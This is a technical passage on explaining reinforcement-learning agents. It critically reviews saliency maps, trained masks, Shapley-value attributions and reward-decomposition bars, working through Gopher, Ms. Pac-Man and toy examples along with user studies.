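An experiment on recorded Gopher screens would decide between the two explanations. It would replace the score in every screen the network receives with one from another point in a game, then recompute the ground bar. As a control, it would also recompute the bar after an equally large change to a part of the screen where the map is dark. If the bar moves much more for the score than for the control, the network uses the scoreboard and the map was faithful. If changing the score hardly moves the bar, Grad-CAM misplaced the heat.

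A second version would keep the score's approximate size but remove any change in it between consecutive screens. If only this version changes the bar, the network uses the score as a sign that a reward has just arrived.

Even if the network does use the score, its predictions, including the ground bar, may still be accurate, because the score is always on the screen in normal play. Relying on the score would be a flaw in an agent that had to play without the score display, and the label "ground" would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the network was looking at the holes.

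The map for the predicted reward needs the same kind of test, even though it looks sensible. Michaud and colleagues trained another network to predict the reward for reaching a goal block in a small grid. The heatmap suggested that the network used only the second of two consecutive images, and they guessed that it predicted a reward whenever that image showed no goal block. When they deleted the block, the network predicted a reward of about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block, it predicted about 0, although the agent had just reached the first. The heatmap alone would not have proved this rule. Heat on the farmer and the ground in Gopher likewise doesn't show that the network has learned that filling holes earns points.

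### Masks that train along with the agent

As a remedy, the Hamburg researchers made the agent learn its heatmaps. For each component $i$, a small network produces a mask $m_i(s)$, and multiplying the feature maps $\psi(s)$ by this mask lets only part of the information through. They built two versions of this method.

In R-Mask, the agent knows only the total reward. One network per component predicts a share of it from that component's masked features, and the shares must add up to the total:

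$$r \approx \sum_i R_i\bigl(m_i(s)\,\psi(s),\ a\bigr)$$

The agent then learns its component Q-values from these estimated shares. In Q-Mask, the agent receives the separate rewards, and each component Q-value must be computed from masked features.

Each mask should let through enough features to predict the reward or choose the action (sufficiency) while hiding as much as possible (sparsity). Masks for different components should let through different information (orthogonality). "Lite" versions of both methods leave out the training terms for sparsity and orthogonality.

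The researchers also trained the feature maps to stay the same when the scoreboard's influence is reduced. To reduce it, they split each screen into spatial frequencies and mixed the strengths of those frequencies with those from a screen without a score. They kept the positions of the frequencies, which carry most of the layout. This is an indirect way to remove a few digits, since it alters the whole picture and may leave the digits readable. Because the training discouraged use of the score, a mask that avoids the scoreboard is not independent evidence that an agent ignores the score.

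A larger problem with using R-Mask to check reward bars is that its masks restrict only the reward predictions, while its Q-values still come from the full screen. The ground mask could therefore cover only the holes even if the ground bar depends on the on-screen score. The paper still prints these masks next to Q-value bars and uses both to explain why the farmer moves left.

Q-Mask does restrict the bars' inputs. The researchers found that its Gopher masks were less distinct than R-Mask's and included some spurious objects. They suspect that the agent had linked its rewards to changes in the displayed score. If so, the Q-values in this game rely on the scoreboard, which would support the Grad-CAM map they dismissed.

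A mask's shape can also convey information. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) warns that methods that train a mask and a predictor together can encode the prediction in the mask. The Q-Mask network computes the mask from the whole screen, so it could leave a patch of sky visible on whichever side the gopher is on. The Q-network could then infer the gopher's location from the position of the patch, while the heatmap would show only sky. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a mask leaves out a feature only when its value is in a certain range, so the omission reveals that the value is in that range.

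### What the fidelity scores count

To test R-Mask, the researchers ran the agent's Q-networks on the masked features and counted how often the best action was the same as with the full screen. They call this share fidelity:

| | Gopher, R-Mask | Gopher, Lite | Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask | Ms. Pac-Man, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 84.58% | 79.92% | 65.75% | 88.16% |
| Sparsity (lower means more hidden) | 0.106 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.932 |
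| Orthogonality | 9.43 | 2.8 | −8.449 | 32.74 |
| Game performance | 14.54 | 12.48 | 27.86 | 29.65 |

The researchers point out that a mask that hides nothing would have a fidelity of 100%. The Lite masks in Ms. Pac-Man hide almost nothing, so their 88.16% fidelity is weak evidence. The Gopher result is better evidence because R-Mask hid far more than its Lite version and still preserved more of the agent's choices. A comparison with random masks of the same size would make it stronger. The lower figure in Ms. Pac-Man is hard to interpret because the Q-networks had trained on full screens, so masked features were unfamiliar to them.

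But fidelity counts only actions, so masks can score well and belong to the wrong bars. Suppose that the gopher is next to a hole on the farmer's left, and that someone swaps the masks. The gopher network now sees only the hole, and the ground network sees only the gopher. Because gophers come out of holes, each network can still guess roughly where its reward is. These numbers are invented:

| | Left: gopher + ground | Right: gopher + ground | Choice |
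|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | Left |
| Swapped masks | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | Left |

This screen counts as a success because the choice is the same, even though both masks show the wrong object and every bar has fallen by at least a third.

Masking part of an image could remove most of the reason for an action without changing which action the agent prefers. In one published Gopher scene, moving left had component Q-values of 0.882 for the gopher and 0.683 for the ground, while moving left and hitting had 0.486 and 0.730. Moving left was therefore 0.396 higher on the gopher component and 0.047 lower on the ground component. If masking reduced the gopher advantage to 0.05 and left the ground component unchanged, moving left would still have the higher total, even though 87% of its gopher advantage would be gone. Measuring the change in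 each component's advantage would reveal this loss, but checking only whether the preferred action changed would not.

With R-Mask, a person also has to look at the finished masks and decide which is "gopher" and which is "ground", because the agent is trained only on total rewards. Swapping the two names would not change fidelity, so the reward predictions are a better check on the names. In a scene with a reward of 0.95, the networks for the two masks predicted 0.827 and 0.199, and the true components were 0.8 and 0.15. Getting this close without training on the components is a real success, although this is a single scene.

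### An orthogonality score that can't be read

The paper is inconsistent about whether higher or lower orthogonality is better. The caption of its results table describes higher values as better, but the main text describes lower values as better, and an appendix cites the 32.74 for Ms. Pac-Man as a sign that the masks are too similar.

The formula doesn't settle what a high score means. The researchers describe the score as the overlap of two masks, but they add the sizes of the masks and subtract the overlap, which gives the total area covered. On a screen of 100 cells, two separate masks of 10 cells each would score 0.20, and two identical masks of 10 cells would score 0.10. That fits the caption, but two identical masks of 50 cells would score 0.50, so a high score can also come from large, identical masks. The printed values can't come from this formula anyway, because some are negative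 and the highest is 41.06, while a share of the screen must be between 0 and 1. The scores therefore provide no usable evidence that the masks separate the components. Dividing the overlap by the combined area would give 0 for separate masks and 1 for identical ones, whatever their size.

### A toy task with known causes

In Monster-Treasure, the agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid, gets 2 points for reaching the treasure and loses 2 for stepping onto the monster. The input is six numbers, the coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure, so the researchers could write down the masks they wanted. The treasure mask should hide the monster's coordinates, and the monster mask should hide the treasure's.

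The researchers scored each method by its distance from these masks, counting a value below 1 as effective. Q-Mask averaged 0.507 and R-Mask 1.913. R-Mask scored worse mostly because its treasure mask included the monster's position. In Gopher, the researchers had preferred R-Mask based on how the masks looked. They attribute the difference to the toy task's simplicity. Another possible reason is that Q-Mask was given the separate rewards while R-Mask had to infer them, so the comparison doesn't show that masking Q-values is better than masking reward predictions.

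R-Mask's reward predictions in one state, with the treasure on the right and the monster on the left, show what can go wrong when an agent learns only from totals:

| Move | Treasure component | Monster component | Sum | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.288 | −0.290 | 1.998 | 2 |
| Down | 0.280 | −0.262 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Left | 0.287 | −2.189 | −1.902 | −2 |
| Up | 0.312 | −0.295 | 0.017 | 0 |

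The paper calls these estimates accurate, which is true of their sums. But the treasure component is about 0.29 too high for every move, and the monster component is too low by a similar amount. These errors cancel in the sum, so the total reward can't be used to correct them. The component Q-values add up such estimates over successive steps, so the reward bars could be much further off.

The "correct" masks are also correct only for immediate rewards. Suppose the treasure is three cells to the agent's right and the monster is in the cell just before it. With a discount factor of 0.95, moving right would have a treasure value of 1.81 if the path were clear. Walking around the monster takes two more steps, so the true value is 1.63. An accurate treasure bar therefore depends on the monster's position, yet a mask that hides this position counts as correct. Q-Mask earned slightly less than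 R-Mask in this task, 1.97 against 2. The researchers attribute the difference to early training, when the masks may hide useful information, but the monster's missing coordinates could also have contributed.

### When one reward makes another possible

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent gets 0.25 for a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for each ghost, and it can eat ghosts only for a while after eating a pill. R-Mask's ghost and pill masks often looked alike. The rewards add up at every step, as the researchers assume, although they say the link between ghost and pill rewards violates this assumption. The link conflicts instead with the aim of orthogonality, which favors different masks even where two components depend on the same object.

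For Q-values, the pill should appear on both maps. Suppose Pac-Man can eat a pill now and a ghost four steps later. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, and ignoring other rewards, the pill bar is 1 and the ghost bar is 5 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 4.07. Without the pill, both bars fall to 0. If brightness shows the change in points, the pill should be about four times as bright on the ghost map as on the pill map. A viewer who expected each map to highlight the object in its name would reject a correct ghost map, and training for orthogonality would tend to remove the pill from it.

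The maps for immediate rewards are easier to separate. The ghosts turn blue once Pac-Man has eaten a pill, so their colour is enough to predict the reward for eating a ghost, and the pill need not appear in the map.

Dots were difficult in a different way, because R-Mask predicted their reward poorly and seldom produced a compact mask for them. The researchers point to the size of the rewards. A 10% error in predicting a ghost's reward is twice as large as the error from missing a dot altogether. They also note that the dots are spread over the whole maze. A correct mask for the dot component may therefore have to cover much of the screen, which the sparsity objective would penalize.

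## Shapley values: heatmaps required to add up

In the Ms. Pac-Man example with a pill now and a ghost four steps later, the ghost bar is 4.07. Deleting either the pill or the ghost lowers that bar to 0. A saliency map that deletes one object at a time therefore gives 4.07 to each, which adds up to twice the value the map should explain. Shapley values avoid this double counting. They come from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's winnings among its members.

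### Sharing one bar between two objects

To explain a Q-value, one treats the parts of the input as the team and the Q-value as its winnings. The parts join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it causes when it joins. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With two objects there are only two orders:

| Order | Credit to the pill | Credit to the ghost |
|---|---|---|
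| Pill joins first | 0 | 4.07 |
| Ghost joins first | 4.07 | 0 |
| Average | 2.035 | 2.035 |

The two averages add up to 4.07, which is the bar. For $n$ parts the formula is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all parts, $C$ is a group that has already joined, and $v(C)$ is the value when only that group is present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group $C$ comes before part $i$.

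Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 seats. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party gets a Shapley value of 1/3. They list four properties of the method:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value with every part known, minus the value with none known.
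- Linearity: a part's credit for a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of its credits for each function.
- Symmetry: two parts that always make the same difference get the same credit.
- Nullity: a part that never makes a difference gets no credit.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. Beechey and colleagues incorrectly add that nullity follows from the other three. A rule that divides the value equally among all the parts has those three properties, but it violates nullity by giving credit to parts that do nothing.

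### One agent, three quantities to explain

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a framework called SVERL and extended it in 2025. The difficulty is that an agent needs its whole input, while the formula requires a value for every subset of it. SVERL averages over the states that the agent visits and that match the known inputs. It does this separately for three quantities:

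- Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a given action.
- Performance is the reward the agent would collect if it had to act on partial information in this state and acted normally everywhere else.
- The value estimate is the reward that the agent or an observer predicts. Hiding inputs changes the prediction but not how the agent acts.

Their example is a car that passes two junctions. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows the signs, loses 1 point per turn and gains 10 at its destination. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination equally fast, but at the second, a right turn takes the car off the map. Direction and distance each identify the junction, so knowing one is as good as knowing both.

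| Junction | Quantity | One or both inputs known | Neither known | Credit to each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First | Performance | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Value estimate | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | Performance | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Second | Value estimate | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

The performance of 4 is the average of 9 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn. The estimate of 8.5 is the average prediction at the two junctions. At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect its score.

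In 2023, Beechey and colleagues criticized earlier researchers for applying Shapley values to a value function and reading the result as an explanation of behaviour or performance. In one of their grid worlds, moving north is best in every state and is worth 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above. In the bottom row, the agent's vertical position gets a Shapley value of −0.5, because knowing it lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would go north even without knowing its vertical position, so the position contributes nothing to its performance.

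Explaining the gap between two actions doesn't remove the problem. In that grid, moving south is worth 7 from either row, so north leads by 1 in the bottom row and by 2 in the row above. The vertical position again gets −0.5, this time because it changes the size of north's lead, even though north is better in both rows.

Reward bars are predictions, so the value-estimate calculation is the right one for checking a component saliency map. A performance map measures something else and can look completely different. When an agent plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly against a perfect opponent, every game is a draw and every predicted return is 0, so the value-estimate map is blank. On the performance map, the brightest squares are the opponent's two marks, which show the agent where to block.

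In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue gets a large positive credit for performance because it narrows down the possible codes, but a large negative credit for the value estimate because a clue of 0 would have left only one.

Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board has about 175,000 states, which is close to the limit of exact calculation. One opened square gave the only clue to the second mine's location, and it got the most credit for both behaviour and performance. The value-estimate map instead tended to be positive over opened squares and negative over unopened ones.

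Correct information can get negative credit. In another grid world, an agent that knows nothing about its position has an expected return of 6.83 from one state. Knowing only its horizontal position raises this to 7. Knowing only its vertical position lowers it to 6.5, because the agent becomes more likely to confuse the state with a neighbouring one where another action is best. Knowing both gives a return of 7. The vertical position therefore has a Shapley value of about −0.17.

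The clearest pattern came from a dice game in which the agent may re-roll either of two dice and wins if they total at least 10 when the game stops. With a 3 and a 6, the value estimate is 0.67, compared with an average of 0.66. The 3 gets a credit of −0.22 and the 6 gets 0.23, which add up to the 0.01 difference. Across all 36 combinations, a die gets negative credit exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

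A plausible explanation of Shapley values can be wrong. The 2023 paper reported that a taxi's vertical position mattered more to its performance than its horizontal position, and explained this by the risk of trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues corrected the result because they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. They now warn that people should test any explanation they base on Shapley values.

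### Why the component maps sum to the total map

An attribution method is linear if its map for the sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. The total Q-value is the sum of the component Q-values. If the method is linear, and the input and everything it is compared with stay fixed, then the component saliency maps add up to the map of the total:

$$\phi_i(Q) = \phi_i\Bigl(\sum_c Q_c\Bigr) = \sum_c \phi_i(Q_c) \qquad \text{for every part } i \text{ of the input}$$

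For signed gradients, this is the rule that the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i} = \sum_c \frac{\partial Q_c}{\partial x_i}$$

For signed occlusion, let $x$ be the input and $x^{(i)}$ the same input with part $i$ covered. Then

$$Q(x) - Q(x^{(i)}) = \sum_c \bigl[\,Q_c(x) - Q_c(x^{(i)})\,\bigr]$$

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of such differences. The weights depend only on how many parts are in $C$, so they are the same for every component. Each $v(C)$ is an average of the function over a set of inputs, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Shapley values are therefore linear as long as every component uses the same replacement inputs.

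Two different sums are involved, as the Ms. Pac-Man example shows:

| | Pill component | Ghost component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward bar | 1 | 4.07 | 5.07 |
| Occlusion: pill | 1 | 4.07 | 5.07 |
| Occlusion: ghost | 0 | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Shapley: pill | 1 | 2.035 | 3.035 |
| Shapley: ghost | 0 | 2.035 | 2.035 |

With both methods, each row sums to the total map's value for that object. Each column should sum to the reward bar for that component. This holds for Shapley values but not for occlusion, where the ghost column sums to 8.14.

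The split also shows which reward component each credit comes from. In the car example, the reward has one component for turns and one for reaching the destination. At the second junction, each input's performance credit of 2.5 comes entirely from the destination component, because a wrong turn loses the same 1 point as a correct one but also forfeits the 10 points for arriving. Each input's value-estimate credit of 0.25 comes entirely from the turns component, because the car is always expected to arrive and the sign only shows how many turns remain. A correct value-estimate map for the destination component would therefore be blank over the sign. Credits for behaviour can't be split this way, because the agent chooses by comparing totals and an action's probability is not a sum over reward components.

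If the agent computes its total by adding the components, the component maps sum to the total map even for an untrained network. Checking the sum therefore detects programming errors and inconsistent settings, as the belief map identity does for tabular agents, but gives no evidence that the network has learned anything.

Sampling can also stop the component maps from adding up to the total. Minesweeper's 16 squares already have 65,536 subsets, so larger inputs need approximations, such as the FastSVERL method that *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Simsek, 2025) introduces. If each component uses its own random subsets, the sum of the maps will be off by some random error. Using the same subsets and replacement values for every component avoids this.

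### When effects cancel

Suppose a torch lets an agent find treasure in a cave but also attracts a monster. With the torch, the treasure bar is 8 and the monster bar is −8. Without it, both are 0. The torch's effects on the two components cancel in the total, so the total map is blank over the torch even though both component maps are bright there.

All three maps are right. An experimenter who compared the bars only with the total map would see two bars collapse when the torch disappears and no heat where the torch was, and might wrongly reject the map. The component maps resolve the apparent conflict, but only if they keep their signs and their scale:

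| What the maps show for the torch | Treasure map | Monster map | Their sum | Total map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Half the square | 32 | 32 | 64 | 0 |
| Negative values set to 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Each map divided by its own maximum | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

(The last row assumes that another object scores 16 on the treasure map and that the torch has the largest effect on the monster map.)

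The published methods use all of these operations. Greydanus and colleagues squared the changes, and Anderson and colleagues took absolute values and then rescaled the strategy game's maps. Grad-CAM's last step sets negative results to zero, which breaks the sum. Without that step its maps would add up, at least for components that share the same feature maps, because its weights are average slopes. So a failed sum is not evidence against any of these maps. Researchers who want to use the check should save the signed values, in points, before colouring them.

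Beechey and colleagues prove that an input's value-estimate credit, averaged over all the states an agent visits, is exactly zero, because each credit measures a departure from the average over those same states. A signed summary over a whole game would therefore be zero for every input. Averaging absolute values instead gives a useful summary, but the summaries of the components then no longer add up.

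### Why a correct sum is not enough

Dividing every value equally among all inputs satisfies both kinds of addition. In the corridor with six cells, with a baseline of zero for every component, the gold bar of 8.1 gives 1.35 to each cell and the hazard bar of −1.8 gives −0.3. Their sum is 1.05 per cell, a sixth of the total of 6.3. These maps add up but don't show where the gold is. Moving the colours of every correct map one cell to the left, with the first cell's colour going to the last cell, would also preserve all the sums but put the heat in the wrong places.

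If a linear method's heatmaps fail to add up, there is an error somewhere, but they can add up and still highlight the wrong inputs. Checking whether they highlight the right ones requires an intervention, or at least an expectation about which inputs belong to which component.

In *BEERL*, Terra, Inam and Fersman (2022) wrote such expectations down. They apply an attribution method to the layer that holds the component values, which gives one number for each pair of an input and a reward component. For Lunar Lander, they made a table that rates from 0 to 1 how relevant each of the eight inputs should be to each component. For the velocity component, the table gives 1 to the three inputs that measure speed and 0.5 to the other five. A "focus value" scores how well the attributions fit the table.

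The position component scored 0.848, velocity 0.691 and the side engine 0.785. If the score averages the relevance ratings, weighted by each input's share of the attribution, then equal attributions for all eight inputs would score 0.625, 0.688 and 0.875. By that standard, the position map is clearly better than an uninformative one, the velocity map is no better, and the side-engine map is worse. A low score identifies a component worth an intervention, but it doesn't prove that the agent or the attributions are at fault, because the ratings are the designers' own judgement.

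### What replaces a missing input

A Shapley map explains the difference between a bar and a baseline, usually the average value over many states. In Terra and colleagues' lander, the position component averaged about 100 for every action, before they applied the reward's weights. In a state where that bar is also 100, the credits must sum to about zero, and the whole map may be dark. A large bar with a dark map can therefore mean that the bar is large in nearly every state, so nothing specific to this state explains its size. The baseline should appear next to the map, and every component must use the same kind of baseline.

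The rule for filling in missing inputs can change the map even when the baseline value is the same. Suppose that half of all corridors contain both gold and a hazard, and the other half contain neither. The network computes its hazard bar from the gold's pixels alone, giving −1.8 when it sees gold and 0 otherwise. In a corridor with both objects, the credits must sum to −1.8 minus the average of −0.9, which is −0.9:

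| How the missing object is filled in | Credit to gold | Credit to hazard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the object that is known | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Only with what can occur alongside the known object | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.9 |

The first rule, marginal replacement, correctly shows that the network does not use the hazard's pixels. Under the second, conditional replacement, seeing the hazard implies that gold is present, so the hazard gets half the credit for information the network takes from the gold. Both maps add up, but the second makes the hazard bar seem to depend on the hazard, and a viewer would wrongly take this as confirmation of the bar's label.

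Beechey and colleagues mostly use conditional replacement. They object that marginal replacement can combine inputs into states that cannot exist, such as a corridor with gold and no hazard, where the network's output is hard to interpret. They also doubt that trained networks often ignore an input entirely. *ReShap* (2026), a new method for agents with many inputs and actions, also warns that simple masking can create unfamiliar states and unreliable attributions. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines both kinds of replacement for a model that predicts state values with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are.

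Conditional replacement is suited to measuring what information an input carries. Marginal replacement is better for finding which pixels a component network responds to, despite the strange states it creates. Computing both would be more informative than computing either alone. If the hazard gets credit only under conditional replacement, the credit probably comes from its association with something else. Moving the hazard on its own would test this.

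### Two explanations in one system

*TalkToAgent* offers Shapley attributions and a reward breakdown for the same trained agent, so it is a natural place to compare them. A person asks a question in ordinary language, and several language-model programs choose a method, run it and describe the result. The trained agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and must keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels. Its reward subtracts 100 times the squared error in each lower tank's level and a small penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps.

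After one of these programs splits the reward function into components, the system runs the new code. If the code crashes, another program suggests a fix. According to the main text, an evaluator program also checks whether the code implements the requested reward or policy. However, the evaluator's printed instructions and the reported reliability tests of generated code cover only the alternative control policies that users can request. The paper describes no test that the components add up to the original reward. If the rewritten function left out the penalty for abrupt changes, it could still run without error and produce convincing bars.

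The paper does not compare the two explanations, and they can't be added or subtracted as they stand. The attributions explain the "action value", which here means the voltage the agent sets for a pump, not a Q-value. The bars come from a simulation of the rewards the agent would go on to collect. In SVERL's terms, the attributions describe behaviour and the bars describe performance. For 4,000 seconds, the bars showed that the error in the second tank's level was the largest source of lost reward. One step later, at 4,020 seconds, that error contributed +5.8 to the first pump's voltage. The two results are consistent, but the agent could respond to the error for the sake of either tank, because each pump affects both.

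According to the supplement, the researchers also corrected an error in their Shapley code. The correction slightly changed the published attributions but not the conclusions. The supplement does not describe the error. Checking that the credits add up to the voltage minus its baseline is an easy way to catch some coding errors, but not a swap of two inputs like the one in the taxi example.

*CrystalBox*, by Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, also adds a reward breakdown to a controller after training, so the same mismatch could arise wherever someone explains the controller's actions with one method and its rewards with another. The mismatch would be easy to remove in the water-tank system because the controller has only six inputs, which gives 64 subsets. For each subset, one could hide the other inputs for a single step, simulate what follows and record the return for each reward component.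 The resulting Shapley values would split each input's effect on performance among the two tanks and the pump penalty. They would show whether responding to the second tank's error mainly protects that tank's reward or the first tank's.

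## Pac-Man agents with different goals: what viewers learn from heatmaps and bars

People can misread even a correct heatmap or set of reward bars. To find out what people learn from an explanation, researchers need a question whose answer they already know, so they can train several agents on different rewards and ask viewers what each agent values. Most of these studies use Ms. Pac-Man.

### Choosing the moments to show

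Nobody can watch an agent in every situation, so these studies show viewers a summary of a few moments from its games. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS picks moments when the choice of action matters most. In its original form, it measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) measures a moment's importance by the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, rather than the best and worst. The Atari game has nine actions, and some of them, such as "left" and "up-left", often do the same thing. An agent may hardly ever try some actions, so their Q-values can be arbitrarily low. The new measure can understate a moment's importance, because if the network gives "left" and "up-left" the same high value, the gap is zero even when every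 other move is fatal. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also skips moments too similar to those it has already picked.

Both measures use total Q-values, which is awkward for studying reward bars. If the corridor's exit is worth 7, left and right tie, and HIGHLIGHTS gives this moment an importance of zero even though the bars still show a trade-off.

### Saliency maps over moving pictures

Huber and colleagues trained three DQN agents. The regular agent learned from the normal game score, and the power-pill agent got a reward only for eating power pills. The fear-ghosts agent learned from the normal score but also received −100 whenever a ghost ate it.

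The 133 participants watched a video of five moments for each agent, with ten steps of play before and after each moment. Four groups of 33 or 34 people saw either random moments or moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps. The maps appeared as green patches over the video.

Participants described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they wanted to play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the higher scorer.

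| Moments | Saliency maps | Score for objects | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of moments affected the object scores (p = .008 without maps and p = .00003 with them). Adding maps made no significant difference to either measure. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV moments, those with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions (2.13 against 1.50, p = .088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man.

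When the moments shown were chosen at random, participants with heatmaps scored lower on the object task than those without. The published test was one-sided, checking only for a benefit from heatmaps, and gave p = .965. The same test in the other direction would give about .035, which is weak evidence that the heatmaps lowered scores. Most participants who had heatmaps seem to have ignored them. On average, participants with heatmaps mentioned them in fewer than one of their three justifications for the object task.

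The heatmaps didn't help people tell the agents' goals apart, and Huber and colleagues conclude from this that the agents were not looking directly at their goals. That doesn't follow, because people may have overlooked or misread the maps, or the maps may have been wrong. When the researchers randomized the network's weights, they found that the maps depended too little on its last layers and so hardly distinguished one action from another.

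The object scoring is also doubtful. Participants lost a point if they said that ghosts mattered to the power-pill agent. But a ghost that eats Pac-Man can keep this agent from getting more power pills. The researchers note that agents without a penalty for dying learn to avoid ghosts for this reason. A participant who correctly read a faithful heatmap and named the ghosts could therefore have lost a point.

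### Reward bars beside still pictures

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with reward bars and ran two studies. The first used a simulated highway and had 127 participants after screening. Its four agents got these rewards, plus −3 for a crash:

| Agent | Right-hand lane | Changing lanes | Speeding up |
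|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast and Furious | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Dazed and Confused | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Basic | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The second study used Ms. Pac-Man and had 159 participants. The reward components were normal pills, power pills, edible blue ghosts and dying. The researchers weighted these components differently to produce three agents, one that preferred normal pills, one that preferred power pills and one that preferred blue ghosts.

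Each study again had four groups, who saw random or HIGHLIGHTS moments with or without bars. The groups without bars watched short videos. The groups with bars saw a still picture of each key moment, because the bars change from one state to the next. In the highway study they saw bars for all five actions, and in the Ms. Pac-Man study only for the chosen one. Participants then said, for pairs of reward components, which one the agent gave more weight to or whether it weighted both equally.

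The reward decomposition bars helped viewers significantly in both studies, whether the moments shown were random or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. In the highway study, p was .014 for random moments and .018 for HIGHLIGHTS moments. In Ms. Pac-Man, it was below .001 for both. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for people who did not see the bars (p = .002).

Septon and colleagues suggest that combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars helps when an agent's preferences are close. For the Fast and Furious agent, people shown both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random moments, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% for random videos. For the agent that preferred blue ghosts, the figures were 31%, 20%, 30% and 12%. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time, so no group did better than guessing for the blue-ghost agent.

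It is also unclear how independent the correct answers in Ms. Pac-Man were of the bars. The training rewards alone don't determine what an agent prefers. The normal-pill agent gave all four components the same weight, and a blue ghost was worth at least 20 times as much as a normal pill, but the maze has so many pills that the agent concentrated on them. The researchers therefore determined each agent's preferences by watching its Q-values and actions over several full games. People shown the bars saw some of the same kind of numbers that the researchers had used to write the answer key. Their success shows that people can read the bars, but it is little evidence that the bars are accurate.

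The bars may be inaccurate because Septon and colleagues trained the agents with HRA. In the unlocked corridor, HRA's bars for going right are 8.1 for gold and 3.6 for the exit. A participant who saw those bars would say that the agent cares more about gold than about the exit. That answer would count as correct because it matches the training rewards of 10 and 5, even though the bars predict rewards the agent never receives.

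### Why 60% against 37% is not a fair contest

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with saliency maps had earned 37% of the possible points in the task about an agent's strategy, compared with 60% for people with reward bars.

These percentages come from different tests. In the study with bars, guessing would earn about 33%, so 60% is only two fifths of the way from guessing to a perfect score. In the study with maps, participants lost points for choosing wrong objects. For the power-pill agent, four of the six choices lost a point, so picking at random would score below zero on average.

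The two studies also used different agents and presented the explanations differently. Septon and colleagues used still pictures partly because the earlier study had found that people had trouble following a heatmap in a video. They also admit that reward bars may have suited their task too well. When the question is whether the agent prefers pills or ghosts, bars labelled "pills" and "ghosts" come close to showing the answer directly, while a heatmap has no such labels.

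A fairer comparison would show both explanations for the same decomposed agent on the same still screens. Viewers would say which reward the agent expects most of and which object's removal would change its action. The first question should favour the bars and the second the maps.

### Naming an unknown agent's goal

*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) reports two surveys. In the first, 26 student volunteers rated five kinds of explanation for Atari agents. The two kinds of saliency map averaged 2.5 out of 5, while the three kinds of video averaged between 3.3 and 4.0. These ratings show only what people liked, so the second survey tested understanding with questions that had correct answers.

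For the second survey, Towers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One got a reward for each dot (normal pill), one for energy pills (power pills) and ghosts, and one for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly. The 100 participants saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision and had to pick that agent's goal from the four. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanations:

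- a video of what the agent did after a similar screen in its records
- a chart of the next 40 rewards the agent expected, from the temporal decomposition method, with a summary written by a language model
- a sentence naming the agent's next action
- a SARFA saliency map for that action

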